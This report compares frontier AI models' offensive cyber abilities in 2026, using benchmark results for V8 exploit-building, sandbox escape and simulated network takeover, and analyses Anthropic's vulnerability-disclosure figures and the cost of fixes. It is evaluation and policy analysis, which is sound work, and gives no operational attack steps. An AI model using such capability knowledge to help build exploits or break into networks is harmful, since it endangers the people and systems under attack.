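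Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. Two equally good models that each succeed a little under half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer Mythos Preview was also the only model to have completed the Cooling Tower range, which is further evidence that it was ahead.

### Building exploits

The clearest evidence of a lead comes from ExploitBench, a test developed by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for one flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. A program then checks the exploit for 16 capabilities. The most basic are reaching the flaw and causing a crash. The more advanced ones are reading and writing memory, then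 escaping V8's sandbox, and finally running any code the attacker chooses ("arbitrary code execution").

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran ExploitBench with its own software. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the available capabilities, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%, each with a sampling error of about one percentage point. CAISI had turned off the external safeguards on all three models, so the scores don't measure what an ordinary customer could get from the models.

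The gap looks larger at the top of the scale. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports, from the benchmark's own leaderboard, that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 2. Their average scores were 9.90 and 5.51 out of 16 (about 62% and 34%), a wider gap than CAISI measured. The software around a model also affects the result. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that GPT-5.5's two full successes came only with a proprietary set-up.

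Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, though the benchmark's developers checked the transcripts. Cheng and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the only model tested that could reliably escape the V8 sandbox, but Bugcrowd reports that GPT-5.5 bypassed it about half the time. Both report that GPT-5.5 rarely went on to run its own code.

Lee also examined some of the exploits by hand. For one flaw from 2023, the known public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt before the target notices.

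Mythos Preview's lead was smaller on another test, ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit, with some of the usual protections switched off. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, managed 15, according to Cheng and colleagues. Both new models were far ahead of what had been available two months earlier, and Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was modest by comparison.

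The table puts the main scores side by side. CTF-Archive is CAISI's collection of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems.

| Test | What is measured | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (CAISI's run) | Share of exploit capabilities achieved | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% |
| ExploitBench (leaderboard) | Flaws with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 21 | 2 | – |
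| ExploitGym | Working exploits, of 898 flaws | 157 | 120 | – |
| CTF-Archive | Problems solved | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% |
| The Last Ones | Complete attacks, of 10 | 3 (early version), 6 (newer version) | 3 | – |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

### A combined estimate, and why early comparisons disagreed

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) plots each model's score against its date and fits a straight line to the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a score that the line would have reached about 7 months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

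The best estimates put Mythos Preview about four months further ahead of trend than GPT-5.5, but the two intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. "7 months ahead of trend" means that if progress had continued at its earlier pace, the leading models would have reached this level around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. It does not mean that rivals would need 7 months to catch up. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, which suggests that progress was already faster than the earlier pace.

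The index mostly measures exploit-building, so it can't establish how good the model was at finding flaws. It also combines results from tests run by governments, academics and the developers themselves, and Epoch AI had to read some scores off published charts.

Epoch AI traces much of the public disagreement over Mythos Preview to confusion between two versions. Some testers had an early, pre-launch version, while Glasswing participants received a stronger one on 7 April. Claims that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview were often true of the early version. The well-known AISI result of 3 in 10 also came from an earlier version than the one AISI retested.

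Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models. A test is "saturated" when the best models score close to the highest achievable score, so a better model could not score much higher. That limit may be below 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview had essentially saturated two widely used tests, Cybench and CyberGym.

AISI met the same problem when it estimated the longest tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it had calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted, but the test set contained only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per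 task, because without a limit they succeeded too often for it to estimate a length. The two models' similar scores are therefore weak evidence that they are equally capable.

### Finding flaws

No comparable public test existed for finding flaws in source code. The nearest equivalent Epoch AI identified is Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz benchmark, in which a model must find a flaw in an open-source program and at least crash the program. Mythos Preview did so 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time. This is a real difference, but the figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own models.

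Users' reports are mixed. CVE records from organisations using Mythos Preview rose sharply in April and May, but Epoch AI notes that increased spending on the search for vulnerabilities could explain much of the rise. At the heavily examined curl project, the model added very little to what earlier AI tools had found. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* quotes XBOW, a penetration-testing company with access, as calling Mythos Preview "extremely powerful for source code audits", though XBOW found it less powerful at confirming that an exploit worked. This is nearly the reverse of the benchmark pattern, possibly because XBOW's work includes testing live websites as well as reading code.

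Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging how serious a flaw was and in raising fewer false alarms. That advantage can still matter a great deal, because people have to check each candidate finding.

The most widely quoted challenge to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, the security company whose scanner had supplied the flaws for HoF-Bench. AISLE claimed that small, cheap models, some open-weight, could recognise flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. It gave eight models the relevant code for two of these flaws. All eight identified the one in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. Only one fully identified the other, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another partly identified it.

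AISLE gave the models a good deal of help by selecting the code that contained the flaw and suggesting in its prompts what to look for. In the OpenBSD prompt, it asked them to consider how two comparison operations behaved when a sequence number passed its maximum and started again from zero, which is close to the flaw itself. Anthropic, by contrast, had given Mythos Preview the whole program and, in effect, asked it to find a vulnerability. The FreeBSD flaw was also much easier than the OpenBSD one. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than the memory can hold, and textbooks contain many examples.

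A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters so much which code a model is tested on. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 5 contain a serious flaw. A cheap model recognises all 5, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. If it is tested on only the 5 flawed functions, it gets a perfect score. If it is run over the whole program, it produces about 500 false alarms along with the 5 real findings, so a reviewer would have to check about 100 reports for each real flaw. A test on selected code measures whether the model can recognise flaws, but not how much work its false alarms would create.

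Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, tried a version with fewer hints. It gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the same two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most attempts failed even when Semgrep pointed the models to the right function.

AISLE's argument does not depend entirely on hints written by people. Software can split a program into small pieces, send each to a cheap model and run further checks to discard false alarms. In a later experiment, AISLE used such a system to find the FreeBSD flaw again with cheaper models, though it did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw. HoF-Bench, in which the best inexpensive model recovered 68% of known flaws in files chosen for it, suggests the approach works on many ordinary flaws. AISLE sells such a system and so has a commercial interest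 in this conclusion, as Anthropic does in the opposite one.

Attackers must exploit a flaw as well as recognise it. AISLE asked its models to reason about how someone might exploit the flaws, but not to build and run working exploits, which it accepted might require a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The study therefore weakens the claim that only a restricted model could find such flaws, but does not affect the evidence from ExploitBench.

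### OpenAI

GPT-5.5 was released to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. On The Last Ones, it matched the early version of Mythos Preview but trailed the version that Glasswing participants had. On ExploitBench, it was well behind Mythos Preview at building V8 exploits. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and Axios reported that outside tests suggested it was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. But OpenAI had not meant it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's ExploitBench results are a reason to doubt that GPT-5.5-Cyber fully matched Mythos Preview.

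By July, OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic on the network test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had probably passed Mythos Preview at exploit-building by August, when it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, while Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17.5%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have used a different time limit or different software around the model. Such differences are less likely to explain the larger leads that followed, with scores of 42.4% for the general model GPT-6 Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber in November.

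On 1 December, AISI published a much harder test, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted route of attack. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models took control of the network in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

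Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received only a goal, to obtain the main administrator's password hash for the research part of the network. They formed and tested hypotheses about the services they encountered, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

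This result also has limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection software but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models make their connections look internal, which gave them an easier start than AISI intended. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on this range, so we cannot tell from this result whether Anthropic's newest models are ahead or behind. Even so, it shows that by December the level Mythos Preview had reached in April was no longer near the frontier.

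### Google

Google's progress is harder to date. In the spring, Bugcrowd placed Google's Gemini models among those that could gain some control inside the V8 sandbox, well short of Mythos Preview's full exploits. Epoch AI's data include CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks designed by the security company Irregular. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs.

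Google says that Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September, can find and patch critical flaws. Google decided to give vetted defenders the unguarded version first, which suggests that it judged the model's abilities dangerous enough to restrict access. Google may have matched the restricted model in September, but this can't be established without scores for both models on the same tests.

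### Chinese and open-weight models

Less than three months after Glasswing began, Mallett (2026) reported in the press article *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* that a Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities and that the US government was concerned. The claim is about finding flaws, where Mythos Preview's lead was least certain.

Government tests suggest that Chinese open-weight models were still well behind Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at that time. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Overall, CAISI rated its cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

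Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the model's parameters later that month. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. The early Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April, while GLM-5.2 had reached only 11. By this time, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

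Kimi K3 did much worse at exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a score of 76.2% for the leading US models, so they had moved well past Mythos Preview while open-weight models were still approaching it. The article suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the gap. If so, restricting a model could slow its imitators a little, because they can collect fewer of its answers.

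Irregular was more impressed by Kimi K3's performance in long attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, and closed models began to complete some of its scenarios early in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 had reached the same threshold. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders, but its result was the best Irregular had recorded for an openly available model in October.

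The gap on network attacks narrowed again in November. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks and compared OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak with an open-weight model from DeepSeek. OpenAI's model completed about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's about 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report. In the harder scenario, which required passing through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

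Low prices partly make up for lower reliability. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker with many targets may not care which attempt works. Repeated attempts are less useful against a single, well-watched network, because failures may alert the defenders.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At that lag, counted from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November. But AISI warned against this kind of projection. Its estimate compared open models with closed ones released up to February, before the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

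The next table dates replication by developer and skill. "Level" and "ahead" refer to Mythos Preview unless the entry names another model.

| Developer | Network attacks | Building exploits | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Level with the early version in April; ahead of Mythos 5 in July | Behind in May; probably ahead by August | Close by May, according to users' reports |
| Google | Date not established | Behind in spring; possibly level by September | Possibly level by September, on Google's account |
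| Chinese developers of open-weight models | First complete attack in July; close to a restricted OpenAI model in November | Well behind in July; date of replication not established | Some showcased flaws within reach in April, given selected code |

### Anthropic's forecasts

According to Axios, Anthropic estimated when it announced Mythos Preview that another company would release a model with similar cyber skills in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI caught up sooner than that on every measure for which there is evidence. It took weeks to match Mythos Preview on network attacks and probably about four months on exploit-building.

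On 2 June, Anthropic made a different prediction, that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class" models and could release them without safeguards against misuse. It had already written on 22 May that such models would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. The June forecast's window began on 2 December 2026 and runs until June 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

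The evidence so far supports the forecast that other companies would catch up more than its claim that "many" would. OpenAI has clearly passed the level of Mythos Preview, and Google may have. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have models that can carry out long attacks on simulated networks, but their published exploit scores are below that level. The forecast also lacks a definition of "Mythos-class". Several companies qualified by July if completing The Last Ones once is enough, but far fewer qualify if a model must write full exploits for about half of ExploitBench's V8 flaws. An evaluator who wants to score the prediction next June should choose the test now.

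### What early replication implies

Within five weeks of the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that AISI had found the two models comparable and that OpenAI's was generally available. He added that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more help from the user. On this view, Anthropic's restriction was pointless because attackers could get the same capability elsewhere.

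That argument also depends on GPT-5.5 having been comparable at the tasks that made Mythos Preview dangerous, and on attackers having been able to use it for those tasks. The ExploitBench results are evidence against the first condition. The tests don't establish the second, because OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and the testers measured it without the external ones. If attackers could easily get around the safeguards, Anthropic's restriction gave little protection after late April except against the most advanced exploits. Otherwise, the relevant date is when attackers could run a comparable model of their own.

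Open-weight models caught up no earlier than late July for attacks on weakly defended networks, nearly four months after the announcement. They took longer for full browser exploits, since Kimi K3 produced none. A state with its own advanced models may not have had to wait at all. The head start was therefore zero, about two weeks, about four months or longer, depending on the attacker and the kind of attack.

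The same dates support the opposite view, that it was urgent to use the head start. If a rival is about to release a similar model, defenders have little time to find and repair flaws first, so each lost week matters more. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders in the same way. On this view, the developer should admit defenders quickly and pay for patching, because a two-month restriction helps very little if most maintainers receive their first reports in the third month.

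People who call the restriction pointless are judging how much it withheld from attackers, while those who call for urgency are advising defenders on how to use the time before attackers catch up. Both can be right if that time was short and defenders did little with it, so the urgency does not prove that a programme worked.

Early replication also makes restriction less harmful to defenders. Those outside Glasswing could use GPT-5.5 from late April, and verified ones could use it with fewer refusals, so they were not limited to February's models. The harm grows again if restrictions continue after attackers have open-weight models, because the restrictions then mostly hinder people who follow the rules. By November, some security researchers were complaining that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for general defensive work, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight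 models with the guardrails removed (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026).

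## What do counts of vulnerabilities found and fixed show?

Defenders' head start lasted about two weeks over some attackers and four months or more over others. Its value depends on how much defenders fixed in that time. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on this, and they show that its models find real bugs in open-source software far faster than people fix them. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

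### From candidate to patch

Anthropic searches open-source code for vulnerabilities with its own models and lists the results on a public dashboard. According to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company has engaged six outside security firms to check candidate findings. A firm reproduces the bug, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for them.

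The table sets the November figures beside those that Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Share in May | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | – | – |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 8.3% of candidates | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 90.8% of reviewed | 94.2% of reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 27.1% of confirmed | 31.0% of confirmed |
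| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 70.7% of all reports | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 6.9% of candidates | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 90.9% of all reports | 71.5% of all reports |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.1% of all reports | 12.4% of all reports |

Anthropic uses "disclosed" to mean reported to maintainers, not made public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list.

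The share of reports with a patch doubled between May and November, but the number of reported findings without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, as Anthropic added 3,491 reports and 532 patches. Maintainers were producing about 23 patches a week. At that pace they would need almost four years to work through the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more, though many of these findings will turn out to be duplicates or too minor to fix.

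By November, the firms had also confirmed 4,147 findings that had not gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of these are bugs that somebody else had already reported, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. About 28,000 more candidates had neither had an outside review nor gone to a maintainer.

Dividing patches by reports is a little unfair to the maintainers, because some of the reports were only days old. The reports from May are a better test, since maintainers had had all of them for at least five months by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the patches must be for later reports, although Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce.

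The May and November figures are not perfectly comparable. Those for May cover only Claude Mythos Preview, while those for November also include other Claude models, some of them publicly available. Anthropic has also changed how it counts reports. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reports fell between October and November because the company found that many of them duplicated its other findings. Anthropic said in October that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The November total for such reports is 3,225, so many maintainers had probably spent time on the same bug more than once.

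These totals come from Anthropic's own search of other people's software. They don't measure what Project Glasswing's partners did with Mythos Preview, though press coverage often treats them as the project's results. Anthropic's search is closer to an alternative described by Ee and colleagues, in which a developer keeps a dangerous model to itself and gives outsiders its findings. The dashboard is therefore better evidence about that alternative than about giving defenders access.

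### What the true-positive rate includes

The true-positive rate of 94.2% is the 6,009 confirmed findings divided by the 6,376 that the firms reviewed. A finding counts as a true positive if the firm judges the bug to be real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. They may leave it unfixed because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the faulty code or the project was never meant to protect against that kind of attack. Anthropic bases this figure on the firms' judgments, not the maintainers', which come later. It acknowledges that the firms may wrongly confirm or reject findings, and describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

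A small test suggests how much the definition of a true positive matters. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers first checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. One was invalid, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and the remaining 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The dashboard's definition would count 96 of the 97 (99%) as true positives, but only 85 (88%) were both real and new.

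The reviewed findings are also unrepresentative of the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. As of May, Mythos Preview had rated 27% of all candidates high or critical, but such findings made up about 92% of those reviewed. This could bias the rate upward, because a finding rated serious may come with a working exploit that makes it easy to confirm, or downward, because the model may have exaggerated it. Multiplying 37,966 by 94.2%, which gives nearly 36,000, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many real flaws Claude has found.

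Duplicates are another reason for caution. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities and their exploitation, has followed Anthropic's list of individual findings since May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, out of 7,349. According to Anthropic's glossary, that label applies only to a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The increase therefore mostly shows that Claude had found the same bugs repeatedly, though Garrity takes it as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. If the unreviewed candidates overlap as much, there are far fewer distinct flaws than candidates.

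*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a September analysis of the same list, gives better evidence for the danger of delay. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws with published details before Anthropic reported them. That is a small number, but the maintainers had found and fixed those flaws without any help from the programme.

### Disagreement over severity

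Claude Mythos Preview rates the severity of each finding first, and human reviewers often lower the rating. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, they confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that it had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. This estimate is more careful than the raw count, but it depends on the unreviewed findings being serious as often as the reviewed ones.

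Maintainers gave lower severity ratings than Claude did. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so maintainers can have agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. The gap might be even wider across all findings, because maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, and maintainers often don't publish one for a bug they consider trivial.

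The dashboard's figures are much more favorable. It compares Claude's severity ratings with the outside firms' for 1,868 findings, and the two match exactly in 88.0% of cases. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms gave 1,373 (96%) one of those two ratings. The selection of findings could explain why these figures are so much higher than the 62.4% from May. The comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it reports the serious ones first, so findings that a firm rejected or marked down are less likely to be included. Newer models may also have become better at judging severity, but the figures can't separate that from the effect of selection.

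Some of the disagreement arises because maintainers know how people use their software and which attacks it is supposed to withstand, while Claude often runs without their rules for rating severity. Anthropic points out that one maintainer may give a low rating to a flaw that another would call critical. The maintainers' ratings are still more useful to an evaluator, because maintainers decide what to fix first.

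### The curl case

The data-transfer tool curl is the best-documented case, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the project's verdict on each batch of vulnerability reports. People have tested and audited curl's roughly 176,000 lines of code for years, so new vulnerabilities are hard to find.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reports that he accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but never received access. Someone who already had the model scanned curl instead and sent a report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team examined them for several hours and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about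 twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives among them.

Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVE records. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing", and saw no sign that it was notably better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. The main weakness in that comparison, as Stenberg pointed out, is that the earlier tools had the easier bugs to find. One scan of one exceptionally well-tested program is also weak evidence about the thousands of projects that nobody has examined so closely.

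The scan did not find all of curl's flaws either. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and the rest low. A community effort had found them after the Mythos report, and one had been in the code for 25 years. In October another release fixed 22 more. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated one of those high severity, only the third curl flaw since 2021 to get that rating. When a restricted model finds few flaws in a program, that is therefore weak evidence that few remain.

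By then Stenberg was more positive about Anthropic's tools. The Russian trade article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026) reports that he said the scanner had helped find several problems, including one of the most serious curl vulnerabilities of recent years. The curl project joined OSS Scanner at the end of October and received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email on 5 November.

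Early press accounts of this batch give partial counts, because the team had assessed only some of the reports by then. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the final verdicts. The team confirmed five reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

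The success rate for this batch depends on whether an evaluator counts real problems or vulnerabilities. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the dashboard's true-positive rate, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity flaw, which explains part of the difference. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, so the batch is not a fair test of findings that Claude rates as serious.

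The results were similar for the encryption library wolfSSL, according to the same Russian article. Only 2 of its 74 reports were false, but only 5 had led to CVE records. More records may follow.

### What Glasswing's partners report

The figures from Glasswing's partners are larger and harder to check. On 22 May, Anthropic announced that most of its about 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month, and that the total was more than 10,000. Anthropic credits this total to the partners in one part of the announcement and to itself and the partners together in another, so it is unclear whether the total includes Anthropic's own open-source findings. The announcement also omits who rated the severity and how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

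Two partners' results are more detailed. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, of which it rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*).

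Mozilla's figure is the most informative of the three totals because it counts repairs and the people who rated the flaws also had to fix them. Anthropic notes that it is more than ten times what Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with an older public model, Claude Opus 4.6. The system Mozilla had built around the model also mattered. It generated test cases, ran them on many machines at once, discarded known issues and followed each bug through to the release. These totals don't show how much of any partner's increase came from access to Mythos Preview.

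Outsiders can see only part of the partners' work. By 9 November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. That count would not include flaws that a partner found with the model but credited to its own staff or fixed without a CVE record.

Mozilla fixed everything in its count, while Anthropic knew of patches for only 6% of its open-source reports at about the same time. This suggests that owning the code makes a large difference. Mozilla's engineers are paid to fix Firefox and decide when to release it. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, provides further evidence. Within three weeks of its launch, customers had used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies repairing their own code.

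### The cost of an accepted fix

Finding a candidate vulnerability can be very cheap, and the lowest figures have attracted the most attention. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, which produced what it described as several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic couldn't have known beforehand which runs would succeed. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean between 24 and 48, which gives an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding, not including the cost of checking them.

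They propose a simple model that includes the later work. The cost of one finding that maintainers accept and fix is:

*C*_accepted = (*C*_G + *C*_V + *C*_R + *C*_T) / (*N* × *π*)

*C*_G is the cost of generating the candidates with the model. *C*_V is the cost of validating them, which includes reproducing each bug and removing duplicates. *C*_R is the cost of preparing patches and tests, and *C*_T is the cost of the maintainers' work to prioritise, review and release the fix. *N* is the number of candidates, and *π* is the share that are genuine vulnerabilities. Validation costs depend on *N* because someone has to look at every candidate, while *C*_R and *C*_T arise only for the genuine ones. The formula excludes a separate term for proving that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

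An earlier project provides realistic values for *N* and *π*. Before Glasswing, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for two weeks and sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. The share *π* is therefore 19.6%, or about five reports for each accepted vulnerability. The costs in the next table are invented and assume that an hour of skilled work costs $150, each report takes two hours to validate, and each accepted vulnerability takes another eight hours to patch and test and five hours to review and release.

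| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | Assumed total | $10,000 |
| Validation | 112 × 2 hours × $150 | $33,600 |
| Patches and tests | 22 × 8 hours × $150 | $26,400 |
| Maintainers' review and release | 22 × 5 hours × $150 | $16,500 |
| **Total** | | **$86,500** |

The cost of running the model, in the first row, comes to $89 for each of the 112 candidates. The total comes to about $3,930 for each of the 22 accepted fixes, 44 times as much. If the model cost nothing to run, an accepted fix would still cost about $3,480. Cutting validation from two hours to one would save more, lowering the cost to about $3,170. A developer that wants more fixes for its money should therefore first make its reports quicker to check.

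The formula counts every accepted flaw as fixed. If maintainers fixed only 11 of the 22 and spent no time on the others, the cost per fix would rise to about $5,910, because the same search and validation would have produced half as many fixes. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still unfixed.

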